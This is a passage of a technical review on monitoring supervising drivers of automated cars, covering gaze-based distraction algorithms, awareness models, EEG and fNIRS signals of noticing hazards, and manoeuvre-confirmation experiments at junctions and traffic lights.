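A more direct method adds up the time the driver spends looking away. AttenD, a well-known algorithm for detecting distraction, does this with a time buffer. As *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* explains, the buffer drains while the driver looks away from the road ahead and refills while they look back at it. If the buffer empties, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

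The original buffer holds two seconds. Suppose that it drains and fills at a rate of one second per second, and that a driver approaching the junction alternates between a phone and the road:

| Time | Where the driver looks | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1.2 s | Phone | 0.8 s |
| 1.2–1.7 s | Road | 1.3 s |
| 1.7–2.7 s | Phone | 0.3 s |
| 2.7–3.1 s | Road | 0.7 s |
| 3.1–3.8 s | Phone | 0 s: distracted |

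No glance at the phone lasted longer than 1.2 seconds, so a rule that flags only single glances of two seconds or more would have missed this driver. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 53 m before the buffer runs out.

A full buffer is weak evidence that the driver has noticed the red light. The algorithm would have added the same amount for the half-second look at the road whether the driver saw the light or a cyclist on the pavement. A single buffer for the road ahead also drains when a driver looks left and right for crossing traffic, as a careful driver should.

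A later version, AttenD2.0, deals with this by using several buffers. According to *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, they correspond to targets such as the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument cluster. Some are always active, while others are added when the road layout or traffic rules require them, for example at a slip road where the driver has to check to the side. Each buffer fills when the driver looks at its target and drains when they do not, and the driver counts as inattentive if any buffer runs empty. A traffic light could have its own buffer if the car has detected the light.

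### Estimating awareness object by object

Other models estimate which objects on the road a driver is aware of. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) predicts this from features such as how long ago the driver last looked at an object, how long they looked at it and how close their gaze came to it.

Gopinath and colleagues, whose work comes partly from the Toyota Research Institute, produce a map of the scene with a value between 0 and 1 at each point. The value estimates "attended awareness", their term for what a person has recently looked at and is probably still aware of. In their model, awareness of an object rises when the driver looks at it, moves with the object across the image and then fades. During training, they push each value towards (1 − ε) times its value one frame earlier, where ε is small. If ε were 0.05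 (an invented figure) and there were five frames a second, awareness would fall to 46% of its starting level three seconds after the driver looked away. They also assume that total awareness stays roughly constant, so paying attention to one thing reduces awareness of others.

To provide data for training and testing the model, 23 licensed drivers watched road videos in a laboratory and supervised the driving as a safety driver would. In some sessions they also had to read snippets of text on the screen. Since nobody can observe awareness directly, other people watched about 54,000 clips with the driver's gaze marked on them. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether the driver was aware of a particular spot.

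With a moderate amount of noise in the gaze data, the model's mean squared error against these ratings was 0.138, compared with 0.425 for a simpler method that spread each gaze point over space and time. The square root of 0.138 is 0.37, so the model's estimates were still coarse, typically wrong by about one and a half steps on the five-point scale. The ratings are also onlookers' guesses, which may be wrong about what the drivers noticed. When Gopinath and colleagues left the ratings out of the training, the error nearly doubled, to 0.262.

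Drivers' reports of what they noticed might make better training data. In a simulator, researchers can record which objects a driver reports noticing, along with the driver's gaze and the exact position of everything on the road. A model trained on this data could help a car warn only about things that the driver has missed and that would affect the car's path.

Traffic lights are hard for any model of this kind because they can change meaning without moving. A driver who last looked at a light two seconds ago, when it was green, has not seen that it is now red. A model that tracks the driver's awareness of the lamp would still give a high value after the light turned red, unless the software reset that value when the colour changed. In the example of the misread light, the car's software still classifies the lamp as green, so nothing would trigger a reset.

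### Predicting what the driver will do at the junction

A system can also predict the driver's next manoeuvre from gaze without estimating awareness. *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze* (2018) models how drivers' eyes move between zones such as the mirrors and the road ahead. A model built only from left lane changes can then estimate how likely a new pattern of glances is to lead to a left lane change.

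In 2020, *Predicting driver behaviour at intersections based on driver gaze* applied a similar idea to junctions with traffic lights. The software recognises the light and relates its position to the driver's three-dimensional gaze, their head movement and the distance from the centre of the light. A deep learning model uses this information to predict whether the driver will turn or go straight on, 3 to 4 seconds before the car reaches the junction. At a steady 50 km/h, the car is then 42 to 56 m away, which leaves room for ordinary braking.

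The prediction could reveal a conflict, for instance if the driver's glances suggest a right turn and the car is about to go straight on. It is less useful for the misread red light, because the model would output "straight on" both for a driver who has seen the red and expects to stop before continuing and for one who hasn't seen it. It is also unclear whether such a model would work for supervising drivers, who have more freedom to look elsewhere.

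### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

All of these methods treat a look at an object as evidence that the driver noticed it, which is often but not always right. In "looked but failed to see" crashes, a driver may look towards an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, link such errors to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere.

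People can miss hazards even while looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, who showed people pictures of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether the scene was safe to drive in. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it.

Some drivers may see a hazard and then forget it. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019), 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulator and pulled out at a junction with vehicles approaching from both sides. On some trials the simulation stopped as they began to pull out, and they had to report what was coming. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, although 11 of them had looked directly at it.

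These 11 drivers had looked at the motorcycle they forgot for about as long as at one they did report, so requiring a longer minimum glance would not obviously have helped to identify them. But an average of 2.2 seconds had passed since their last look at the motorcycle they forgot, compared with 1.0 second for the one they remembered. They had also turned their heads more often after looking at the one they forgot. The sample is small, but the results support the assumption that awareness fades, and they suggest that the time since a glance may matter more than its length.

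Drivers also miss changes that happen while they are looking the other way. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* reports a simulator experiment in which the scene changed while the driver was looking towards the other side of the junction. Even people with normal vision missed some changes, and individuals differed widely. Conditions are similar when a light turns red while the driver checks a mirror.

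A driver can also notice something without looking directly at it. The fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, covers about 2 degrees, which is only 1.4 m across at 40 m. But researchers often put the area from which people can extract information in a single fixation at about 30 degrees across. At 40 m that is a circle 21 m wide, big enough to take in most of a junction. A driver watching the car in front could therefore notice a traffic light turn red without the eye tracker recording a look at it.

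Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that experienced drivers can stay in their lane using only peripheral vision, but that drivers forced to rely on it respond slowly when the car ahead brakes suddenly. Clutter also makes it hard to tell similar objects apart in peripheral vision. A driver might notice that a light has turned red without knowing whether it is the one for their lane.

### How much a recorded glance is worth

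An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these errors. Suppose that, before checking the driver's gaze, the software estimates a 90% probability that they have noticed the red light. When the driver has noticed the light, the eye tracker records a fixation on it 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the driver saw the light in their peripheral vision or the camera lost track of their eyes. When the driver has not noticed the light, the tracker still records a fixation 30% of the time, either because they looked without seeing or because the software matched their gaze to the wrong object.

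If the tracker records a fixation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the driver has noticed the light as

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.75 = 96%.

If it records no fixation, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

A recorded fixation on the light raises the probability that the driver has noticed it by only six percentage points, because that probability was already high. Without a recorded fixation, the driver has still probably noticed the light. If a car gave a warning whenever it recorded no fixation, it would do so on a quarter of these approaches, and 72% of the warnings would go to drivers who had already noticed the light.

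The result depends on the starting probability and on the quality of the tracker:

| Probability before checking gaze | Fixation recorded if noticed / not noticed | Probability after a fixation | Probability after no fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% / 30% | 96% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% / 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 90% | 60% / 40% | 93% | 86% |

The 50% row might describe a driver whose AttenD buffer has nearly run out. For that driver, the lack of a fixation is a good reason for a warning. The last row shows a less reliable tracker, whose readings barely change the estimate.

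### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

A driver may notice a hazard and still not act, because they expect the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, steering and controlling its speed very reliably. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

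*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined the same 76 drivers in more detail. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h, and the object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds away. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Drivers had learned beforehand that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they were responsible for intervening.

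All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so gaze in those seconds could not have distinguished those who crashed from those who didn't. None of the 21 drivers who crashed used the brakes. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer. The type of object made little difference, with 8 of 30 drivers hitting the inflatable car and 13 of 46 hitting the bag.

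Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could let go. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel might still help in other situations, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

Trust was a much better guide to who crashed. After the event, 46 drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the object, and 26 reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and nearly all of them said they had expected the car to act. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers typically started steering 1.1 seconds before it and the low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds, a difference of about 16 m at 70 km/h.

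The drivers answered these questions afterwards, so crashing may have affected what they said about their trust. They also knew they were in an experiment, on a track with no other traffic and with a safety driver in the back seat, so some may have felt less need to intervene than they would have on a public road.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, similarly found that drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when supervising hands-off automation than when driving manually, although there was little reliable difference in when they first looked at the hazards.

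A look at the red light can't show whether the driver is about to brake or is waiting for the car to do it, but gaze over a longer period may help. In a separate analysis summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, Tivesten and colleagues examined the Volvo drivers' behaviour in the half-hour before the object appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road ahead too little, had kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or had been slow to respond to reminders to pay attention. Looking at the road too little was the most common of these patterns, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

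## Detecting from brain signals that an occupant has noticed a light or a hazard

EEG might show whether a driver who glances at a red light has registered it and is getting ready to brake, which the glance alone cannot show. Researchers have found brain signals of both noticing and preparing to brake, in simulators and in real cars. However, the people in these experiments were driving by hand or watching pictures and videos, and the software usually did well only on people whose recordings it had trained on. None of the experiments tested a driver supervising an automated car that was about to run a red light.

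### Turning brain activity into a decision

An EEG cap holds electrodes against the scalp to measure voltages of a few millionths of a volt (microvolts). Yang, Tan and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing used a cap with 64 electrodes and conductive paste, and sampled the voltages 1,000 times a second (*EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

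The raw recording also contains slow drift, interference from power lines and large voltages from blinks and tense muscles. To clean it, Yang and colleagues kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz and measured every voltage relative to two electrodes behind the ears. They replaced the signals from faulty electrodes with estimates from the others. They then removed bursts of eye and muscle activity using an algorithm fast enough to run live.

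Next, the software cuts the recording into time windows. A simulator logs exactly when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, so researchers can extract the seconds around that moment. They also subtract the average voltage from shortly before the event, so that leftover drift doesn't look like a response. On the road, the software has the time of an event only if the car's sensors detected it. Otherwise, it has to slide a window along the recording and make a new decision every fraction of a second.

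Finally, a classifier assigns each window to a category, such as "preparing to brake" or "not preparing", after training on windows that researchers have labelled. Classifiers vary widely in how much data they use. The traffic-light experiments described below reduced each second to four voltages from one electrode, while Yang and colleagues' neural network used 300 samples from each of 54 electrodes, or 16,200 numbers, to judge whether an event was dangerous.

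Detection is difficult mainly because the brain's response to one event is small compared with its other activity. Suppose the response is 8 microvolts and the background varies by about 20. Averaging 86 repetitions would cut the background to 20/√86, or about 2 microvolts, and the response would stand out. Published plots of brain responses are usually averages of this kind, but a system in a car has to detect the response to a single red light.

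Researchers mainly report the results of such single decisions as area under the curve (AUC) or balanced accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive window higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of windows classified correctly, calculated separately for positive and negative windows and then averaged. Guessing between the two classes therefore gives 50%, even if one class is much more common.

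### Responses to surprise and to waiting

The P300 is a rise in voltage that peaks about 300 milliseconds after an event that surprises a person or matters to what they are doing. When Yang and colleagues showed passengers a pedestrian stepping out, the P300 came after about 300 milliseconds if the pedestrian came from the right and about 400 if from the left, probably because the simulated car drove on the right and people on the far side were harder to spot. The response was weaker or later when the hazard was a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a clear action to trigger the response.

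A traffic light turning red is a clear trigger, so a driver who notices it might well produce a P300. A car that continues at the same speed is more like the vehicle ahead, because the danger grows without any single moment that reveals it.

The contingent negative variation (CNV) is a slow negative shift in voltage that builds after a warning, while a person waits for a cue to act. It lasts from about 300 milliseconds to several seconds, is strongest near the crown of the head and usually ends sharply when the cue arrives. A similar shift, the readiness potential, precedes movements that people make without a cue.

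A car could take a P300 as a sign that the driver has registered an event, and a CNV as a sign that they expect to act soon. The section on correcting and training the driving software covers error-related potentials, a separate signal that the brain produces in response to perceived mistakes.

### Yellow warns and red demands action

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne worked with Nissan on using the contingent negative variation (CNV), an anticipatory brain potential, at traffic lights. *Action Prediction Based on Anticipatory Brain Potentials during Simulated Driving*, by Khaliliardali, Chavarriaga and colleagues, treats yellow as a warning that requires no action yet and red as the cue to brake. A driver who has noticed the yellow light and intends to stop should therefore produce a CNV while waiting for the red.

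The car would combine this signal with its own detection of the light. If the light is changing and the driver produces no CNV, the car treats the light as unnoticed, warns the driver and gently starts to brake. This leaves the driver time to finish braking and avoids a sudden emergency stop. If the driver does produce a CNV, the car does not need to intervene, though it could help by starting the braking smoothly.

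The experiment they published in 2015 used a countdown instead of traffic lights. Eighteen people drove along an empty simulated highway at 100 km/h. At unpredictable moments, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 appeared on the screen at one-second intervals, followed by the word "Stop", and the driver had to brake immediately. After another countdown, the word "Start" appeared, and the driver had to accelerate. Each person braked about 86 times and accelerated about 91 times.

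The classifier had to distinguish the last second before "Stop" or "Start", when the driver was about to act, from the earlier seconds of the countdown, when the driver did not have to respond to the next number. It used the voltage near the crown of the head at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds before the next number or word. Adding electrodes did not significantly improve the results.

The average AUC was 0.83 for braking and 0.79 for accelerating. For braking, half of the drivers had an AUC of about 0.90 or higher, but the range was from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.99. A product based on this signal would work very well for some people and not at all for others.

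Khaliliardali and colleagues then moved a half-second window along the recording in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, as a car would have to do. The classifier detected 77% of the periods before an action. Detection peaked about 320 milliseconds before either the movement or the cue, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The difference matters because leg-muscle activity began to rise, on average, about 200 milliseconds before the cue. People who have just watched a countdown know when "Stop" is coming and can start to move early. If the 320 milliseconds refer to the cue, the brain signal preceded the leg-muscle activity by only about 120 milliseconds.

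### From a countdown to real lights

*BCI based on Neural Correlates of Anticipatory Behavior during Driving* (Khaliliardali, 2016; BCI stands for brain-computer interface) describes two further experiments that used traffic lights, one in a simulated city and one in a car on a closed road.

| Setting | People | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway | 18 | Countdown | CNV found; AUC 0.83 for braking and 0.79 for accelerating |
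| Simulated city | 10, over three days | Traffic light | CNV found; pattern of offline results similar to the countdown experiment |
| Closed road | 8, over two days | Traffic light | CNV found; for one driver, AUC 0.72 for braking and 0.88 for accelerating |

In the simulated city, drivers saw the classifier's live output and their own reaction times on the second and third days. Their anticipation before braking improved, probably because of this feedback. This would help a driver learning to work with such a system, but it also means the results may not apply to someone without practice.

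On the closed road, drivers travelled at up to 65 km/h with no other traffic and braked or accelerated as soon as the light turned red or green. The yellow light always lasted three seconds, and the researchers timed the red so that nobody had to brake hard. Detecting the CNV under these conditions was an achievement, because drivers constantly move their eyes and limbs, which contaminates EEG. But Chavarriaga and colleagues call the single-driver figures preliminary and conclude that decoding has to improve before carmakers can use it. Their review also reports different results for the countdown experiment, with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.79 for accelerating and much less variation between drivers.

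The researchers' filtering probably made the countdown results look better than a car could manage. Because the CNV is slow, they kept only frequencies between 0.1 and 1 Hz, or fluctuations that take one to ten seconds. Their filter was non-causal, which means that the filtered voltage at any moment depended partly on later voltages, which are available in a stored recording but not yet in a moving car. A value from 0.2 seconds before "Stop" could therefore contain traces of the driver's reaction to the word and of the foot moving.

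A causal filter uses only past data, but it delays slow signals, which reduces the early warning that makes the CNV attractive. Khaliliardali designed a new filter to shorten this delay. It made the averaged signals arrive sooner but did not improve classification. The band-pass filter, which keeps only a range of frequencies and was also used in the countdown experiment, worked best when non-causal. For causal filtering, simpler low-pass filters, which remove only the fast fluctuations, did better.

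### What a missing signal means

None of this tested the most important step in the traffic-light proposal, which is inferring from a missing CNV that the driver has not noticed the light. In the countdown experiment, every driver was watching the numbers. The classifier learned to distinguish "I have to act next" from "I don't have to act yet", and both describe an attentive driver. To test the inference, researchers would need drivers who sometimes missed the light and an independent way to tell when they had.

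A supervising driver who sees the yellow light and trusts the car to stop has no reason to prepare a foot movement, and so may produce little or no CNV. The car would then warn the driver that the light is changing, which the driver already knows.

A brain signal of preparation, such as the CNV, could show whether a driver who is looking at a hazard is ready to act, which gaze alone does not show. The drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments who hit an object while looking at it had mostly expected the car to act. If such drivers produce no CNV while drivers who are about to intervene do, EEG could help distinguish the two groups before a crash, though it would be measuring readiness to act more than noticing.

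Even if drivers who notice a light always prepare to brake, a missing signal is weak evidence. Suppose that a driver has noticed the light with 90% probability before the car checks the EEG, and that the car makes one decision per yellow light. It detects a CNV in 77% of drivers who have noticed, as in the countdown experiment, and in 5% of those who haven't, which is an invented figure. If it detects a CNV, the probability that the driver has noticed rises to

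(0.9 × 0.77) / (0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99%.

If it detects none, the probability is still

(0.9 × 0.23) / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 69%.

A car that warned the driver whenever the signal was missing would warn at 30% of yellow lights, and more than two thirds of those warnings would go to drivers who had already noticed the light. At these rates, the signal would be more useful for cancelling unnecessary warnings than for triggering them.

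### How often the software would be wrong

The calculation above allows only one decision per light, but a window that moves in steps of 62.5 milliseconds produces 16 decisions a second, or 960 a minute. If 5% of decisions are false positives, the car gets 48 false detections a minute, which is more than drivers would accept if the car reacted to each one.

Using the detector only when there is a light or hazard to notice would reduce the number of false detections. A three-second yellow light allows 48 decisions, of which about 2.4 would be false detections. In a minute with one yellow light, that is a twentieth of the number from continuous use. It is still more than two per light, so the software would also have to combine decisions, for example by requiring several positive ones in a row. However, neighbouring windows share most of their data, so false detections tend to come in runs,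 and this rule would remove fewer of them than if the decisions were independent.

Restricting the detector to yellow lights also assumes that the car can recognise them. If the software classifies a yellow light as green throughout the approach, the car never checks the driver's EEG. The car could instead use a map to check the EEG on every approach to a junction, however the software classifies the light. The last 80 m at 50 km/h take 5.8 seconds, during which the detector would make about 92 decisions and 4.6 false detections per junction. However, the EEG might show that the driver is preparing to brake for a light that the software has classified as green.

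### Emergency braking and the value of a head start

A driver gets no countdown or yellow light before a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which Haufe and colleagues looked for brain signals in this situation. In a simulator, 18 people drove at 100 km/h, 20 m behind a vehicle that braked hard roughly every 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track.

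In both settings, the brake light produced a visual response at the back of the head, then a P300, then a readiness potential as the driver prepared to press the pedal. Classifiers that combined EEG and leg-muscle activity with pedal positions detected emergency braking significantly better than those using pedal positions alone between about 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the brake light came on. Using a simple live detector in the simulator, Haufe and colleagues estimated that a car could start to brake about 130 milliseconds earlier.

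At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so the lead times correspond to these distances:

| Lead time | At 100 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 130 ms (emergency braking) | 3.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 320 ms (countdown) | 8.9 m | 4.4 m |

Stopping 3.6 m sooner could prevent a collision or make it less severe. But that distance is relative to a driver who brakes anyway. If a supervising driver sees the red light but never presses the pedal, any benefit would have to come from the car acting on a P300 or other sign that the driver has seen the light.

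Blankertz and colleagues also warn that a driver may still change their mind after a preparatory signal appears. A driver may start preparing to brake, realise that it would be better to steer round the obstacle, and cancel the movement. If the car had already braked, the driver would have lost that choice. Tightening the seat belts, another possible response they mention, would do less harm if the driver cancelled the movement.

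### Reading the colour of the light

When a car misreads a light, the most useful information it could get from the driver would be which colour they saw. Several small studies have tried to detect this from EEG. *Spatial Vector-based Approach to the ERP Analysis* (Sultana and Tcheslavski, 2019) cites work from around 2000 in which Bayliss and Ballard found a P300 after red lights but not after yellow ones in a virtual driving environment. They told the two apart with about 85% accuracy, and Lin and colleagues later reported similar accuracy. But their participants had to act according to the colour, so the classifier may have detected the planned action instead of the colour.

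Sultana and Tcheslavski avoided this problem by having four people look at still images of traffic lights. At the most informative moments after an image appeared, their classifier identified the colour correctly almost 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The brain responses to the three colours varied from person to person, and even between electrodes on the same person. Hoque and Tcheslavski (2018), in *Can electroencephalography improve road safety?*, reached 84% and 87% with two other classifiers and did best on yellow. But their method needs the complete response to each image, so Sultana and Tcheslavski think it may be unsuitable for live use.

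The images in the 2019 study each filled most of the viewer's visual field for 0.3 seconds and alternated with a black screen. A traffic-light lamp 30 cm across spans less than half a degree at 40 m, and a driver sees it among brake lights, shop signs and other traffic. A classifier that gets four in ten large, isolated images wrong is unlikely to identify a distant lamp reliably. If it wrongly indicated that the driver had seen red, the car might brake at a green light with another vehicle close behind.

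### Passengers watching for hazards

A passenger in a highly automated car doesn't prepare to press a pedal, so researchers look for signs that the passenger has noticed a hazard. Some researchers at Tsinghua began with near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the forehead and uses the returning light to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain is carrying. The equipment is portable and needs no conductive paste.

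Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal Correlates of Passengers’ Mental Activity Based on fNIRS* (functional near-infrared spectroscopy), had 20 people ride in a simulator while a slower vehicle cut in 25 m ahead. Blood oxygen differed between the low-risk and high-risk parts of the event, but only at a 10% significance level, which is more lenient than the commonly used 5%. They also tested one passenger, a 23-year-old man, in a real car, where he experienced the manoeuvre nine times. They compared averages and did not test whether software could recognise a single event.

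Blood oxygen also changes slowly. To remove noise from breathing, heartbeat and other sources, Zhang and colleagues kept only fluctuations that take roughly 12 to 67 seconds. Such a signal might show that a passenger has been uneasy for a while, but it is too slow to show whether the passenger has noticed a light that turns red three seconds before the car arrives.

EEG is fast enough, and the largest passenger experiment of this kind is by Yang and colleagues. They recruited 15 people and obtained usable data from 11. Each person watched simulated traffic from the viewpoint of someone inside the car, for about four hours in total over four separate days. Participants pressed a key when they heard a sound, which helped keep them attentive. The videos contained 14 types of event but no traffic lights. The events included pedestrians who crossed or stayed on the pavement, vehicles that cut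 in or didn't, and vehicles ahead that braked suddenly.

The software had two tasks. For risk prediction, it had to detect that the car was approaching another road user, using EEG from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds before a possible hazard began. For danger identification, it had to detect that a hazard was occurring, using EEG from 0.2 seconds before the event to 1.0 second after it.

| Task | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
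|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | The same people, on days included in training | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | The same people, on days included in training | 85.0% |
| Danger identification | The same people, on a different day | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | A person not included in training | 64.9% |

The last row matters most for a taxi or a family car, where the software would often be used on people it was not trained on. Each person left out of training contributed on average 222 dangerous windows and 516 harmless ones. If the software were equally accurate on both, it would miss about 78 of the dangerous windows and raise 181 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. A short calibration for each passenger might help, but results were also clearly worse for the same people on a new day, so one calibration may not last.

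Much higher figures in other studies don't contradict this. *Convolutional spiking neural networks for intent detection based on anticipatory brain potentials* (Lutes, Nadendla and Krishnamurthy, 2024) reports detecting the CNV with 99.06% accuracy in 15 people who drove a remote-controlled vehicle and heard a countdown before each stop. But the researchers pooled everyone's recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, so the software was almost certainly tested on people whose recordings it had also trained on.

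### Does 95.3% measure a sense of risk?

The software could have achieved the 95.3%, the most impressive-looking result, by distinguishing an empty road from an occupied one, whether or not the passenger felt any risk. Yang and colleagues took their "safe" windows from stretches where no other road user was nearby and the next event was more than five seconds away. In the "risky" windows, the car was approaching a pedestrian or another vehicle. This difference would be a simpler explanation for the result than the passenger's brain revealing a hazard before it happens.

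A person's brain responds differently to the two scenes simply because they look different. The eyes also move differently when there is something to follow, and traces of those movements may remain in the brain signals after cleaning. Yang and colleagues report pre-event activity near a brain region that controls voluntary eye movements, and interpret this activity as active observation of possible hazards.

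The "risky" class also included events in which no hazard developed, such as a pedestrian staying on the pavement, so a correct answer did not mean that the software had predicted which pedestrian would step out. Yang and colleagues tested this task only on people and days included in training, so nobody knows how far the 95.3% would fall with a new passenger.

A similar problem affects danger identification, though less severely. In the test data for the 85.0% result, 1,320 of the 1,708 "not dangerous" windows came from the safe stretches and 388 from harmless encounters with other road users. Suppose the software misclassified 15% of the "not dangerous" windows, or about 256. If all of those errors were in the harmless encounters, it would have mistaken about two thirds of the encounter windows for dangers and still achieved the same score. The true share could be much lower, but the paper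 does not break the errors down this way.

A fairer test would leave out the empty roads and compare scenes where a pedestrian steps out with scenes where the pedestrian stays put. The events in *PassengerEEG*, the data set from this experiment, have the labels needed for this comparison. To find out whether EEG shows that a passenger has noticed something, researchers could also show the same scene to attentive and distracted passengers. Because the picture would be identical, any difference in the signal would have to come from the person.

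An earlier version of the work, *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reported 85.0% accuracy. The researchers withdrew it from the preprint server arXiv in March 2025, citing ongoing revisions and not mentioning an error. The 2026 version adds the tests on new people.

Yang and colleagues mention alarms and driving actions as possible uses of the signal, but they did not study what the car should do with it. Their neural network takes about 11 milliseconds to make a decision, but it cannot identify a danger until the window of brain signals it analyzes ends, one second after the event begins. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 m in that second. They expect more noise in a real vehicle, where vibration and head movements shift the electrodes. Practical use would also require an electrode cap that works without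 paste.

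## Letting a driver's glance confirm what the car does next

In manoeuvre confirmation, the car waits for the driver's permission before it crosses a junction or changes lane, which can reduce guesswork about what the driver has noticed. The driver gives permission with a pedal, a button or a glance. Without permission, the car stops or stays in its lane.

Requiring confirmation changes what happens when the driver does nothing. An ordinary Level 2 car that misreads a red light as green drives through it unless the driver brakes, whereas a car that needs permission at every light stops at the line unless the driver lets it continue. The drawback is that it also stops at green lights when the driver responds too late.

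### Three ways to give permission

With explicit confirmation, the driver presses the accelerator or a button. With attention-based confirmation, the car proceeds once its software classifies the way as clear and the driver has looked in the relevant directions, such as left and ahead at a roundabout. With a gaze command, the driver tells the car to go by glancing along the planned path. All three methods can fail if the car misreads the scene or the driver.

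| | The car overlooks a hazard | The car detects permission that the driver did not give | The car misses the driver's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | It waits, unless the driver presses out of habit | Rare, because it takes an accidental press | Rare, and the driver can press again |
| Attention-based confirmation | It goes once the driver has made the checks, even if the driver has seen the hazard | It goes although nobody has checked the road | It stops, and the driver has to use the pedal |
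| Gaze command | It waits if the driver keeps looking at the hazard | It goes because the driver happened to look along the path | It stops, and the driver has to look again or use the pedal |

Attention-based confirmation adds little work for a careful driver, who would make the same checks anyway. *Shift the gaze* (Illgner, Miličić and Baumann) cites earlier work in which drivers preferred it to giving explicit permission. But the software checks only where the driver looked, not what they concluded. A driver who looks left at a roundabout and sees a van coming has made the required check, so if the car has failed to detect the van, it will pull out.

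A gaze command might solve this problem. People driving by hand tend to look at crossing traffic first, then look where they want to go at about the moment they accelerate. If supervising drivers do the same, a driver who has seen the van will keep looking at it, and the car will wait.

Explicit confirmation gives the clearest signal, but drivers may get used to pressing to confirm without looking. Suppose a car misreads one red light in 5,000 and its driver confirms without looking at one light in 20. If these mistakes are independent, the car crosses on red once in 100,000 red lights. They probably aren't independent, because low sun can affect both the camera and the driver, and a driver who sees a green light on the dashboard display has less reason to look up. The kind of action may also matter. Illgner and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who confirmed lane changes on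 a touchscreen monitored the road less than those who used a natural action such as steering.

Confirmation also prevents mistakes only where the car requires it. For example, a car that needs the driver's confirmation to set off after stopping at a red light, but not to cross on green, will drive through a red light it has misread as green.

### The BMW and Ulm experiment

Illgner and colleagues, of BMW and Ulm University, compared explicit and attention-based confirmation in a large moving simulator. The drivers were 124 BMW employees who had used adaptive cruise control and lane centring before and did not develop automated functions. They drove for about 50 minutes, from a small town to a city and back. The simulated Level 2 car steered, controlled its speed and responded to traffic lights. It needed the driver's permission to proceed at give-way signs and roundabouts, and to set off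 after a red light.

Drivers in the explicit groups confirmed by pressing the accelerator or a button on the steering wheel. In the attention-based groups, an experimenter watched where the drivers looked and let the car go once they had made the required checks and the way was clear. Sometimes the experimenter held the car back even though the driver had looked correctly, to imitate software that misreads a driver. For each kind of confirmation, braking switched the automation off for some drivers and left it on for others.

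The car also made planned mistakes. It misread three red lights and one green light, and it failed to steer properly four times. With attention-based confirmation it made two more, one at a roundabout and one at a give-way junction. Both times, it set off in front of a vehicle that had right of way after the driver had made the required checks. An emergency brake was available in case a driver did not respond in time.

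A camera on the rear-view mirror tracked the eyes of 54 drivers on the outward journey, with a typical error of about 5 degrees. The researchers counted drivers as looking towards the planned path if their gaze fell within a broad zone. They based this zone on the shape of each junction and on how far drivers in a pilot study had turned their gaze. It extended 15 degrees to each side for going straight on, and from straight ahead to 40 degrees right for a roundabout.

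They then examined the eight seconds around each confirmation. When drivers meant to proceed, the share looking towards the path rose by about 6.5 percentage points a second. The rise was similar for drivers who pressed a pedal and drivers who only watched, so pressing the pedal alone does not explain it. At the roundabout where the car wrongly set off, the share fell by about 6.6 percentage points a second as drivers looked from the path to the hazard.

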